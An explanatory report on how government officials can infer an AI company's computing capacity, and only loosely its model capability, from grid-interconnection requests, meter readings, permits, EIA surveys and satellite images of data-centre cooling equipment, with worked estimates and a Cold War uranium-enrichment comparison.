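# What Compute, Electricity and Chip-Purchase Records Tell a Government About a Company's AI Capability

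## The steps from a record to a judgement about capability

Companies train and run advanced AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a town. Computing on that scale leaves records, including requests for grid connections, building and air-quality permits, chip sales and bills for rented computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that hardware is the easiest input to AI for a state to observe. Officials can count chips, and only a few firms make them, whereas anyone who obtains data, algorithms or a finished model can copy them at almost no cost.

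Suppose an AI company has a model much stronger than anything it has announced. Officials of its government have utility, permit, sales and cloud records, but nothing from inside the company. What can they conclude about the model?

The supposition is a mild one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the leading school mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months, as Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites evidence that companies use models internally, sometimes long before release, and may have commercial reasons to keep their best future systems inside for good. Disclosure rules reach such internal models only loosely. California's SB 53 obliges developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from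 internal use. But neither that law nor the European Union's code of practice specifies what a developer must disclose about the models themselves, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

### Chips, training and power

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. "Compute" means either the processing capacity of such chips or the amount of calculation done on them. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the amount of calculation in a training run is measured in FLOP. Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all to a common unit, usually based on the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. A company's total in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that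 would match its chips in speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

Training is the computation that produces a model, and it has two stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the patterns in a very large body of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then improves particular skills, for instance by rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems.

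Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. But popular models serve so many people that inference takes up most AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite older industry estimates of 60 to 90 per cent.

A site needs electricity for cooling, lighting and electrical losses as well as IT power, which is what the computing equipment itself uses. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of AI data centres, uses a ratio of total site capacity to IT power of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power therefore needs a supply of 120 to 140 MW. An official who mistook the supply figure for IT power would overcount the chips by 20 to 40 per cent.

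Officials also need to distinguish capacity, use and capability. Capacity is how much a company's chips could compute at full load. Use is how much they actually compute, and for which jobs. Capability is what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or completing a research project. A company can own a vast number of chips and use nearly all of them to serve customers, or it can run a very capable model for a few employees on a small part of one building. Utility, permit and sales records are evidence of capacity, and some cloud records are evidence of use. None of these records measures capability, so officials have to infer it.

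### Four steps, four kinds of error

A government starts with a record and infers, in turn, the facility it relates to, the number of chips there, the work done on them, and what the resulting model can do.

Getting from a record to a facility means matching the record to a real site and the site to a company. Some applications describe projects that are later reduced, delayed or never built. Other sites go unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Even when researchers understand a site perfectly in other respects, they may not know its tenant, because AI companies rent computing from cloud providers under terms that are often secret. Missing a site or assigning it to the wrong company tends to leave its entire capacity out of one company's total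 or add it to another's.

Working out what chips a facility holds is mostly arithmetic, and the estimates are off by moderate multiples. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The type of chip adds uncertainty, since newer chips do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. An official who knows a site's power but assumes it uses last year's chips will therefore underestimate its computing capacity.

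The third step is much weaker, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions, run small experiments or sit idle, and the building looks the same from outside. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power reading alone sets only a loose limit on the amount of computation when the operator wants to mislead. The method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) for telling training from inference has so far been tested only on synthetic data, generated from a model of a data centre's power draw. Chips cannot exceed their rated speed, so officials without better evidence can multiply capacity by time to get the most work that a site could have done. The true amount of training could be anything from zero to that maximum.

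The last step is from computational work to capability, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. More training compute does tend to produce better models, in a regular pattern that researchers describe with scaling laws. But Sastry and colleagues, who favour using compute as a tool of governance, call training compute only a high-level proxy for what a model can do. Better methods achieve the same capability with less compute, and outsiders rarely know how far a company's methods have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute longer on each task, rather than from larger models alone. A finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Two companies could therefore spend the same number of FLOP and end up with models of quite different strength, and a government could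 not tell from their electricity bills which model was better.

### From 100 megawatts to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

One example is a hypothetical site with 100 MW of IT power, filled with H100s. It would be about the size of one building at Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Texas. Epoch AI estimates total site power there at 147 MW per building.

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. Each chip also needs a share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it. When Epoch AI has no better figure for a server, it accounts for this equipment by multiplying the chip's power by 1.74, which gives about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) per H100.

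| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 kW ÷ 1.218 kW | about 82,000 | All H100s; overhead factor of 1.74 |
| Peak speed | 82,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Training in 8-bit arithmetic |
| Speed achieved | 1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.40 | about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 40 per cent utilisation |
| Running time | 90 days × 86,400 seconds | about 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds | A 90-day run |
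| Total work | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 × 10⁶ | about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The whole site works on one job |

Only the chip's power rating and speed come from a manufacturer's specification, and even the speed requires a choice. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in eight binary digits. That speed applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data, a technique that most frontier training does not use, so the calculation halves it. Utilisation of 40 per cent allows for the time that chips spend waiting for data and for one another. Both the utilisation and the length of the run are plausible round numbers that no utility or permit record would supply.

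Plausible changes to the assumptions put the total anywhere from about 1 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and most of that range comes from how the company used its chips, not from how many it had. A complete server with eight H100s draws at most about 10.2 kW, according to NVIDIA, or 1.275 kW per chip. Adding the 14 per cent that Epoch AI allows for other computing equipment brings this to about 1.45 kW. The site then holds some 69,000 chips instead of 82,000, and the total falls only slightly, to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but half as fast, would halve the total. So would giving half the building over to customers. All three changes together bring it to about 1 × 10²⁶, while a run of 180 days on the original assumptions would reach 1 × 10²⁷.

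For comparison, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The example would also have exceeded both reporting thresholds in a 2023 American executive order that is no longer in force. Sastry and colleagues write that the order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if the chips shared a fast enough network.

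So an official with a reliable figure of 100 MW could say with some confidence that the company has the capacity for a training run larger than the leading ones of 2025. The figure does not show whether the run took place, and even proof that it did would not establish that the resulting model surpasses the company's public ones.

### A government looking at its own companies

Much of the research on finding undeclared computing concerns treaty verification, in which one state checks on another and must first find the building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the available methods: satellites need no permission from the observed state, aircraft need access to its airspace, and electricity records need the help of its utilities. They judge that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and much harder to find below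 that, though they note that the figure rests on a single open analysis. Even at 10 MW, electricity use alone does not identify an AI data centre, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and large hospitals also draw heavy, steady loads.

A government has more information to start with when the company is in its own country. Its utilities know the name and address behind a 10 MW load, and local authorities hold the permit files. By the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use, researchers had already publicly traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, though knowing the owner does not reveal where a chip is. Where records are missing, a government can require more reporting by law, as the 2023 order did for the locations of large clusters. These powers help most with the first two steps, and can help with the third if cloud providers or the company itself must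 report how they use their chips. For judging capability, a home government's main advantage is that its officials can ask to see the model.

A government can get a company to cooperate by asking. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the Trump administration's request (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). The request followed an executive order that called on certain AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for government review (McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). But OpenAI was preparing to release that model anyway. Under a voluntary review, officials cannot tell whether a company has shown them all its models, and outside records could give them a reason to ask again.

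Unlike a foreign intelligence service, the home government must also respect the legal rights of the company and its customers. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring compute can threaten personal privacy and leak commercial secrets. Cloud records carry both risks because they describe the business of everyone who rents the machines.

A government may also depend on the company it is assessing. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes AI systems spreading rapidly through American government, defence and infrastructure, some of them acting without human oversight, and treats uninterrupted compute as a national security priority. A department that uses a company's models for its own work has a reason to scrutinise that company less strictly, even when the company's electricity use looks too large for the products it sells.

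## Grid requests, meters and on-site power

The developer of a large data centre often has to apply for a grid connection years before the building opens, so this application, called an interconnection request, is one of the earliest official records of a project. The developer tells the local utility where the site is, how many megawatts it will need and when, and the utility passes these details to the regional grid operator. In most of Texas that operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), whose figures show that an application does not always lead to a working data centre.

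The site-level details stay with the developer, the utility and the grid operator. ERCOT publishes its queue of requests only as total megawatts, according to LLI Radar's tracker of those totals, *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. A government can ask the utility for the rest, but the file may name a property developer rather than the AI company that will rent the building.

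### From application to meter

The paperwork changes as a project advances, and so does what an official can conclude from it.

| Record | Who holds it | What an official can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request | Utility and grid operator | Someone has asked for power at a site | Whether the project has land, money or a customer |
| Signed contract | Developer and utility | The developer has taken on legal and financial obligations | Whether and when the building will be finished |
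| Approval to energize | Grid operator | The site may start to draw power | How much it will draw |
| Meter reading | Utility | The site took this much electricity from the grid | Power produced on site, and what the computers did |

Most of the Texas queue is in the first row. In its monthly report for April 2026, ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 gigawatts (GW), or 445,800 MW, of applications to connect by 2033 from "large loads", which in Texas means customers of 75 MW or more. For 321 GW, ERCOT had not received any of the engineering studies that show whether the grid can serve the site. It was reviewing another 93.7 GW, and 22 GW had met a further set of conditions in its planning rules. Another 3.2 GW had approval to energize but was not yet operating. ERCOT observed only 5.9 GW, or 1.3 per cent of the queue, operating.

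Even the 5.9 GW overstates what the sites use at any one time. ERCOT calculates it by adding up the highest consumption it has recorded at each site (*Large Load Interconnection Status Update*, 2026), but the sites reached their peaks at different times. The total also includes cryptocurrency mines and factories.

Meter readings are by far the best of these records for judging a company's present capacity. Suppose a site draws a steady 130 MW. By Epoch AI's ratios of site power to IT power, 93 to 108 MW of that goes to computing equipment, enough for roughly 76,000 to 89,000 H100s. If a building without its own generators has never drawn more than 30 MW, it cannot have run the 82,000 H100s of the earlier example at full load. But a low reading is weaker evidence that the owner has few chips, because the owner may still be installing them or may have left some idle.

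### How much of the requested power appears

Planners build power lines based on these applications, so they have to judge how many are credible. One tool is the realization rate, the share of requested demand that materializes. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025), a presentation on ERCOT's transmission planning, gives two rates that ERCOT calculated from past projects.

The first rate covers projects backed only by an officer's letter, in which a senior officer vouches for the expected demand although nobody has signed a contract. Of the demand that such projects were due to add in 2024, 55.4 per cent was in service by February 2025. The second covers data centres that were due to open between 2022 and 2024. Their demand came to 49.8 per cent of what their developers had requested. For a data centre backed only by a letter, ERCOT multiplied the two:

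100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW

An official who took the 100 MW at face value would expect the site to hold about 59,000 to 68,000 H100s, after allowing for cooling and other overheads. At 27.6 MW, the estimate falls to between 16,000 and 19,000. This reduction is larger than the uncertainty about cooling and servers, so knowing which stage a project has reached matters more than knowing the exact design of its equipment.

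The 27.6 MW may be too low. Multiplying the two rates counts the same shortfall twice if a late data centre was in both samples. The data-centre rate alone would give about 50 MW. Some of the missing demand was probably delayed rather than lost, since ERCOT first measured it only two months after the end of the year in which the projects were due. Both rates also come from projects planned before the recent rush of applications, when the queue was a small fraction of its present size.

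They are also averages, so ERCOT can apply them to hundreds of projects and expect many of the errors to cancel out. An official investigating one company may be looking at one site, which could reach its full 100 MW or never open. For that official, 27.6 MW is a poor prediction of the site's actual load, though it does show how unreliable applications are.

Signed contracts deserve more trust, and ERCOT counted them at 100 per cent in the same planning exercise. But a developer may contract for more power than it needs at first, to leave room for growth, so a contract is better evidence of a company's plans than of how many chips it is running.

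### Speculative requests and Batch Zero

ERCOT's large-load queue has grown much faster than anyone could build. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* puts it at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025. ERCOT's chief executive told a Texas Senate committee that it had reached about 474 GW by June 2026, some 90 per cent of it for data centres (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). Paperwork can also change the total abruptly. LLI Radar attributes most of a 172 GW jump in March 2026 to ERCOT adding 137 newly received submissions to the count.

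The Texas Tribune reported that joining the queue took little more than an information form. Speculators hoping to profit from the boom could reserve a place before they had financed a data centre or won approval to build one. Other requests are duplicates, because a developer who does not know where power will be available first has reason to apply in several places and build in only one. If a company filed three 500 MW applications for one planned campus, an official who added them up would credit it with 1,500 MW instead of 500 MW.

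ERCOT's forecast had this problem. In April 2026 it projected demand of 367,790 MW in 2032, more than four times the record peak of 85,508 MW. ERCOT stressed that it was not predicting what developers would build, and ERCOT (2026) later acknowledged that few people in the industry had found the figure credible enough for planning. ERCOT then offered the state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission, two ways to correct the forecast. One was a new realization rate, which ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) describes as the share of computing projects due to start by 1 March 2026 that had done so. The other, which ERCOT preferred, was to count only projects that passed a new screening process called Batch Zero.

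In June 2026, Texas regulators approved Batch Zero, a single combined study of large loads that can show they are serious (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). Developers must post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $5 million for a 100 MW site, and supply a technical model of how the site will behave on the grid. ERCOT found only about 18 per cent of the 290 models it had examined acceptable on first review.

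Several of the other requirements, which vary with the stage of the project, could help an official connect a building with a company. In a presentation to the regulator in August, ERCOT (2026) listed proof of control over the land, orders for equipment with long delivery times and details of backup generators. Some developers must disclose substantially similar requests made elsewhere, which helps to expose duplicates. Some must confirm that they have a customer for the power, and ERCOT can ask for the binding contract, which could name the tenant, though the tenant may itself be a cloud provider.

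Vegas reported in late July that projects totalling about 205 GW appeared eligible, while 315 projects totalling 274 GW had dropped out because they lacked a qualifying study. The screening had removed more than half of the requested power. But the eligible projects alone came to more than twice the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid, so passing the screening was still weak evidence that a data centre would be built.

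### The Texas survey and audit

Governments can also ask operating companies for information directly, rather than rely on what developers file to get a connection, but this does not always work. Texas's budget law called for the Public Utility Commission to survey data centres about their use of power and water, and some of them did not comply. Governor Greg Abbott cited that failure on 3 August 2026 when he ordered an audit of every data centre advancing through ERCOT's connection process (Abbott, 2026).

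The order covers expected electricity use, on-site generation, and who owns and controls each project. Data centres that do not cooperate are to lose their chance of a grid connection. ERCOT paused approvals to energize data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The pause held up 17 large loads, most of them data centres, that had completed every other step and would eventually draw about 6.6 GW in total, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

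ERCOT issued provisional Batch Zero classifications on 3 September (Baker Botts, *ERCOT Batch Zero*, 2026). Later that month, Weber reported that ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres (*ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December 2026, and a confidential version of one report will identify the projects that did not reply.

Texas has strong leverage over these developers because it can refuse them a grid connection. But ERCOT's plan covers only sites that have not yet started to draw power. A hidden model would more likely be running at a site that is already connected, where that threat no longer works. For those sites the state needs meter records, or a reporting duty with a different penalty.

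### Federal surveys and grid rules

The federal government does not yet measure how much electricity the country's data centres use. A leading estimate, in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), is that data centres will use 11.8 per cent of American electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. The laboratory calculated this from planned shipments of computing equipment and models of how much power each device uses. An official cannot use the estimate as an independent check on chip sales, because it already assumes that the equipment is shipped and switched on.

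The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, is trying to replace such models with measurements. In March 2026 it began three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centres there and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the agency listed questions about annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, building type and size, servers, and the ratio of total power to IT power (EIA, 2026). An official could use a site's own ratio instead of Epoch AI's general assumption. The agency planned a second round in at least three more states, followed by a mandatory national survey.

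On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed that national survey as Form EIA-872. It would go every year to all data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects 1,400 respondents and wants to start in 2027, asking about the previous year. Public comments close on 26 January 2027, and the form still needs federal approval. The notice neither lists the questions nor states that answering will be mandatory. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

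One megawatt of IT power runs only about 800 H100s, so the survey would cover sites far smaller than those in the Texas queue. But an annual total doesn't show when a site used the power. A site that reports 438,000 megawatt-hours for a year may have drawn 50 MW throughout, or 100 MW for six months and nothing for the other six. The total would not reveal a 90-day training run, and officials would receive the figure only after the run had ended. The EIA also plans to publish the results only in aggregate, under a law that protects the confidentiality of statistical surveys.

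In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the EIA to make reporting compulsory and to collect hourly and peak consumption as well as annual totals. Hourly and peak figures would show when a site grew busier. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), also requested separate figures for AI servers and general cloud computing, which would keep officials from counting ordinary web hosting as AI capacity. The senators argued that the EIA already has this authority because a 1974 law obliges major energy users to supply the data that the agency prescribes.

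The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, has focused on how large customers connect to the grid. On 18 June 2026 it issued orders to six regional grid operators that, together with their members, serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. ERCOT is not one of them because most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's jurisdiction. Each operator had 60 days to justify its rules for large loads or propose new ones (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). FERC encouraged the operators to set project milestones and require larger financial commitments as an application advances, which should discourage speculation.

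These orders will make applications more reliable, but officials won't learn much more about any one company from them. They apply to new customers of 50 MW or more, enough for about 29,000 to 34,000 H100s. An earlier Energy Department proposal, summarised by FERC, had set the threshold at 20 MW. Two other measures may help more. FERC has approved a plan under which utilities must report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads, and a bipartisan bill would require the EIA to add computing sites to its existing annual survey of utilities, 商傳媒 reports. Utilities have less reason than data centres to leave questions unanswered, and they can answer from their own meters.

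### Power produced on site

All of these records become less complete when a data centre generates its own electricity. In behind-the-meter generation, the power goes straight from generators on the customer's site to the customer's equipment and does not pass through the utility's meter. The site's total demand is then:

site demand = power from the grid + power generated on site − power sent back to the grid

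If a campus uses 150 MW and generates 100 MW of it with its own gas turbines, the utility's meter records 50 MW. An official who estimated the number of chips from that reading would count only a third of them.

This is still rare, but developers plan much more of it. BloombergNEF found that data centres worldwide had about 2 GW of on-site gas generation running in March 2026 and roughly 114 GW planned across 115 projects (Bloomberg Law, *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says*, 2026). Almost 90 per cent of the projects were in the United States, and around 7.5 GW was under construction. The planned total is as doubtful as the Texas queue, because many of these projects are also at an early stage. But if even a tenth of it were built, on-site gas power would grow more than fivefold, and much more of the country's computing would run on power that grid meters don't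 record.

Even willing companies do not always have reliable readings to hand over. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* describes a renewable power site where a data centre owned by the cryptocurrency miner MARA uses some of the output before it reaches the grid meter. MARA is asking to report the site's total output itself for renewable energy certification, by adding the data centre's consumption to the metered amount. A government that wanted a figure for the data centre would also depend on MARA's numbers, unless it required a separate meter.

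Gas supply is one way to check such numbers. A turbine that turns 40 per cent of the energy in its fuel into electricity needs about 20 million cubic feet of natural gas a day to produce 100 MW. A pipeline company or gas utility measures deliveries of that size because it bills for them. An official can estimate electrical output from those deliveries, but the estimate depends on the equipment. The most efficient plants turn about 60 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so the same gas could support 150 MW. Knowing the make of turbine narrows that range considerably.

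Generator records supply that detail. The EIA already collects the size, type and fuel of generators at grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more, though off-grid sites may not have to report. Gas turbines also generally need air permits, and BloombergNEF drew on permits for its count. These filings mostly describe how much power the generators could produce, which can be well above what the data centre ever uses because companies install spares in case one fails. Fuel deliveries are a better guide to actual output.

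FERC's June orders may help in some regions. For every grid operator except PJM, whose rules FERC is considering separately, they call for clear terms for sites that combine generators with large customers, including how to measure the power these sites take from the grid. Texas is asking about on-site generation in its audit. A home government therefore has several ways to find the power missing from the meter reading, but it can add a generator's output only if it knows the generator exists.

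### What electricity revealed about uranium

Intelligence agencies have tried before to infer a secret programme's output from its electricity use. During the Cold War the Soviet Union enriched uranium for bombs by gaseous diffusion, which takes enormous amounts of power because compressors must force uranium gas through long series of porous barriers. American analysts knew from their own country's plants roughly how much electricity a given amount of enrichment required, so if they could find out how much power a Soviet plant received, they could estimate how much enriched uranium it produced.

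In 1958 Charles Reeves, a power specialist from the Boston Edison company, came across a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonek*. It showed the control room of the Urals electricity grid in Sverdlovsk, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Reeves matched the lines and stations on the diagram to real places using Soviet newspapers, technical articles, old aerial photographs, and reports from visitors and former prisoners of war. From the reconstructed network he could estimate how much power reached the region's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA officer who worked on the problem with him, later described the work in the agency's journal.

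The method gave the CIA a useful measure of how large the plants were. Estimates of how much enriched uranium they produced were less certain, because they also depended on the efficiency of Soviet equipment that no American had seen. In the early 1960s Soviet engineers began to install gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and they kept the technology secret until the late 1980s. A modern centrifuge plant needs about a fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion uses for the same amount of enrichment. Analysts who still assumed the plants used diffusion would have underestimated what each megawatt could produce, even if they had measured the power accurately.

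Reeves succeeded with the part of the problem that resembles counting chips. The part that went wrong resembles estimating capability from compute, because in both cases better methods can raise output without changing electricity use. Estimating AI capability is even harder, because enriched uranium is measured in kilograms and each enrichment technology has a rate for converting electricity into output, while AI capability has no equivalent of either.

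Iraq's programme exposed a different weakness, because foreign governments did not recognise it before the 1991 Gulf War even though its enrichment method needed a great deal of electricity. In the 1980s Iraq set out to enrich uranium with large electromagnetic separators, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up as inefficient. Foreign governments suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, and international inspectors were regularly visiting its declared nuclear sites, but inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War.

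Electricity was of little help in Iraq because nobody had connected it with the right activity. Few analysts expected a country to revive such an old method, and only a small part of the planned equipment was running when the war began. In the Urals, by contrast, Reeves already knew which places to examine, and the plants there were large enough to stand out on a regional grid. American officials have their utilities' customer records, so they start closer to his position. They could still repeat the mistake analysts made over Iraq if they found a heavy electricity user and accepted an ordinary explanation, such as that it was a cloud provider with many customers.

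## Building permits, air permits and satellite images

A company that generates its own electricity can bypass the utility's meter, but it normally still needs permits to build the generators and the data centre they supply. State and local offices hold the permit files, which contain details of equipment that a utility has little reason to record. An official can also use a recent satellite image to check whether the equipment has reached the site.

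### Permits and tax agreements

The air permit is often the most useful of these files. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and operators normally need a permit for them because the engines pollute. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough to carry the whole site at its peak, so a permit for 60 generators of 2.5 MW would suggest a site of about 150 MW. But some companies install much less, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. An official who relied on the generator total in those cases would underestimate the site's peak power demand.

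Applications for air permits, such as those for gas turbines, often include blueprints, the address, the number of buildings planned and the name of the facility's owner. Water permits can help show how a site is cooled, since evaporative cooling needs a large supply of water. Air permits can also contain cooling details. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a Google site in Nebraska, uses a draft air permit as its source for the cooling towers.

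Tax agreements help identify a data centre's owner, because a local government that lowers a developer's taxes in return for investment has to name the party receiving the benefit. Epoch AI used such an agreement in its research on Goodnight, a data centre owned by the developer Crusoe. As with grid applications, the named party may not be the AI company that will use the building.

Permits are good evidence of what a company intends to build, but plans can change. For example, Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. Some local governments do not put their permit files online, which stops outside researchers, but a state or federal agency could still request them.

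Satellite images can reveal errors in a company's account of its progress. In April 2025 Khazna, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

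### From cooling equipment to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's researchers usually first learn of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when their search for part of Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio turned up Amazon and Microsoft data centres nearby. When they know only the county, they look for freshly cleared land in free, low-resolution satellite images and then compare the buildings with a company's known designs.

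Three features help analysts tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Free images with a resolution of ten metres are enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were built. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel or better.

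Cooling is the most informative of the three because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity relates to its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers identify the type of unit, count the units, and calculate:

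IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a number somewhat above 1 because the cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting.

The researchers estimate the number of chips from IT power, as in the earlier 100 MW example, and convert it to H100-equivalents. If they don't know which chips a site holds, they infer the type from what its owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

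That inference matters a great deal, as the Omaha site shows. Epoch AI credits each building there with the same IT power.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

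Epoch AI estimates that the third building has almost three times the computing capacity of the first because it assumes the third has newer Google chips. An official who measured both buildings' power perfectly but assumed they had the same chips would make a larger error than the cooling calculation is likely to produce. The last two rows are much less certain because Google had cleared land for those buildings but had not started construction by May 2026.

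The opening dates are also estimates, since no image shows when Google installed the chips or switched them on. Epoch AI treats the first building as operational from April 2024 because by then its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five.

### Accuracy of the estimates

Omaha also provided one of the best checks on the cooling model. An image of one building showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The permit gave the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat:

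144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = about 212 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, but both are for cooling. Even with an overhead of 1.2, the largest plausible for a Google site, 210.5 MW would correspond to 175 MW of IT power, more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI lists for each building. A company may install more cooling than its computers need, as a reserve or for later growth. An official who counts the towers correctly therefore still needs other evidence of how much computing they serve.

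Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model's estimates were very close in both. In other cases, it compared the model's estimates with other figures, such as IT power estimated from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of those figures. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. Product specifications suggest that a unit's real capacity could be double or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI's overall margin, the factor of 1.4 given earlier, is a more cautious guide than the comparisons. For a site estimated at 100 MW, it gives a range of about 71 to 140 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside that range.

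Comparing several independent sources can narrow the range of a power estimate. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, some from direct reports of capacity and others from Epoch AI's own models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Its estimates for xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis varied more. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

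Misidentifying equipment can distort a power estimate more than miscounting it. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They might not have noticed the same mistake if it had only doubled a 50 MW estimate. An official with the equipment list from the permit file would be much less likely to confuse the two.

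Forecasts of when sites will open are less reliable than estimates of what is already there. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of total power by July 2026. Its later figures put Amazon's New Carlisle site, xAI's Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene at or very close to that level. But they put Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, at 636 MW of IT power, which would be at most 890 MW in total. Meta's Prometheus is not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which has 473 MW of IT power.

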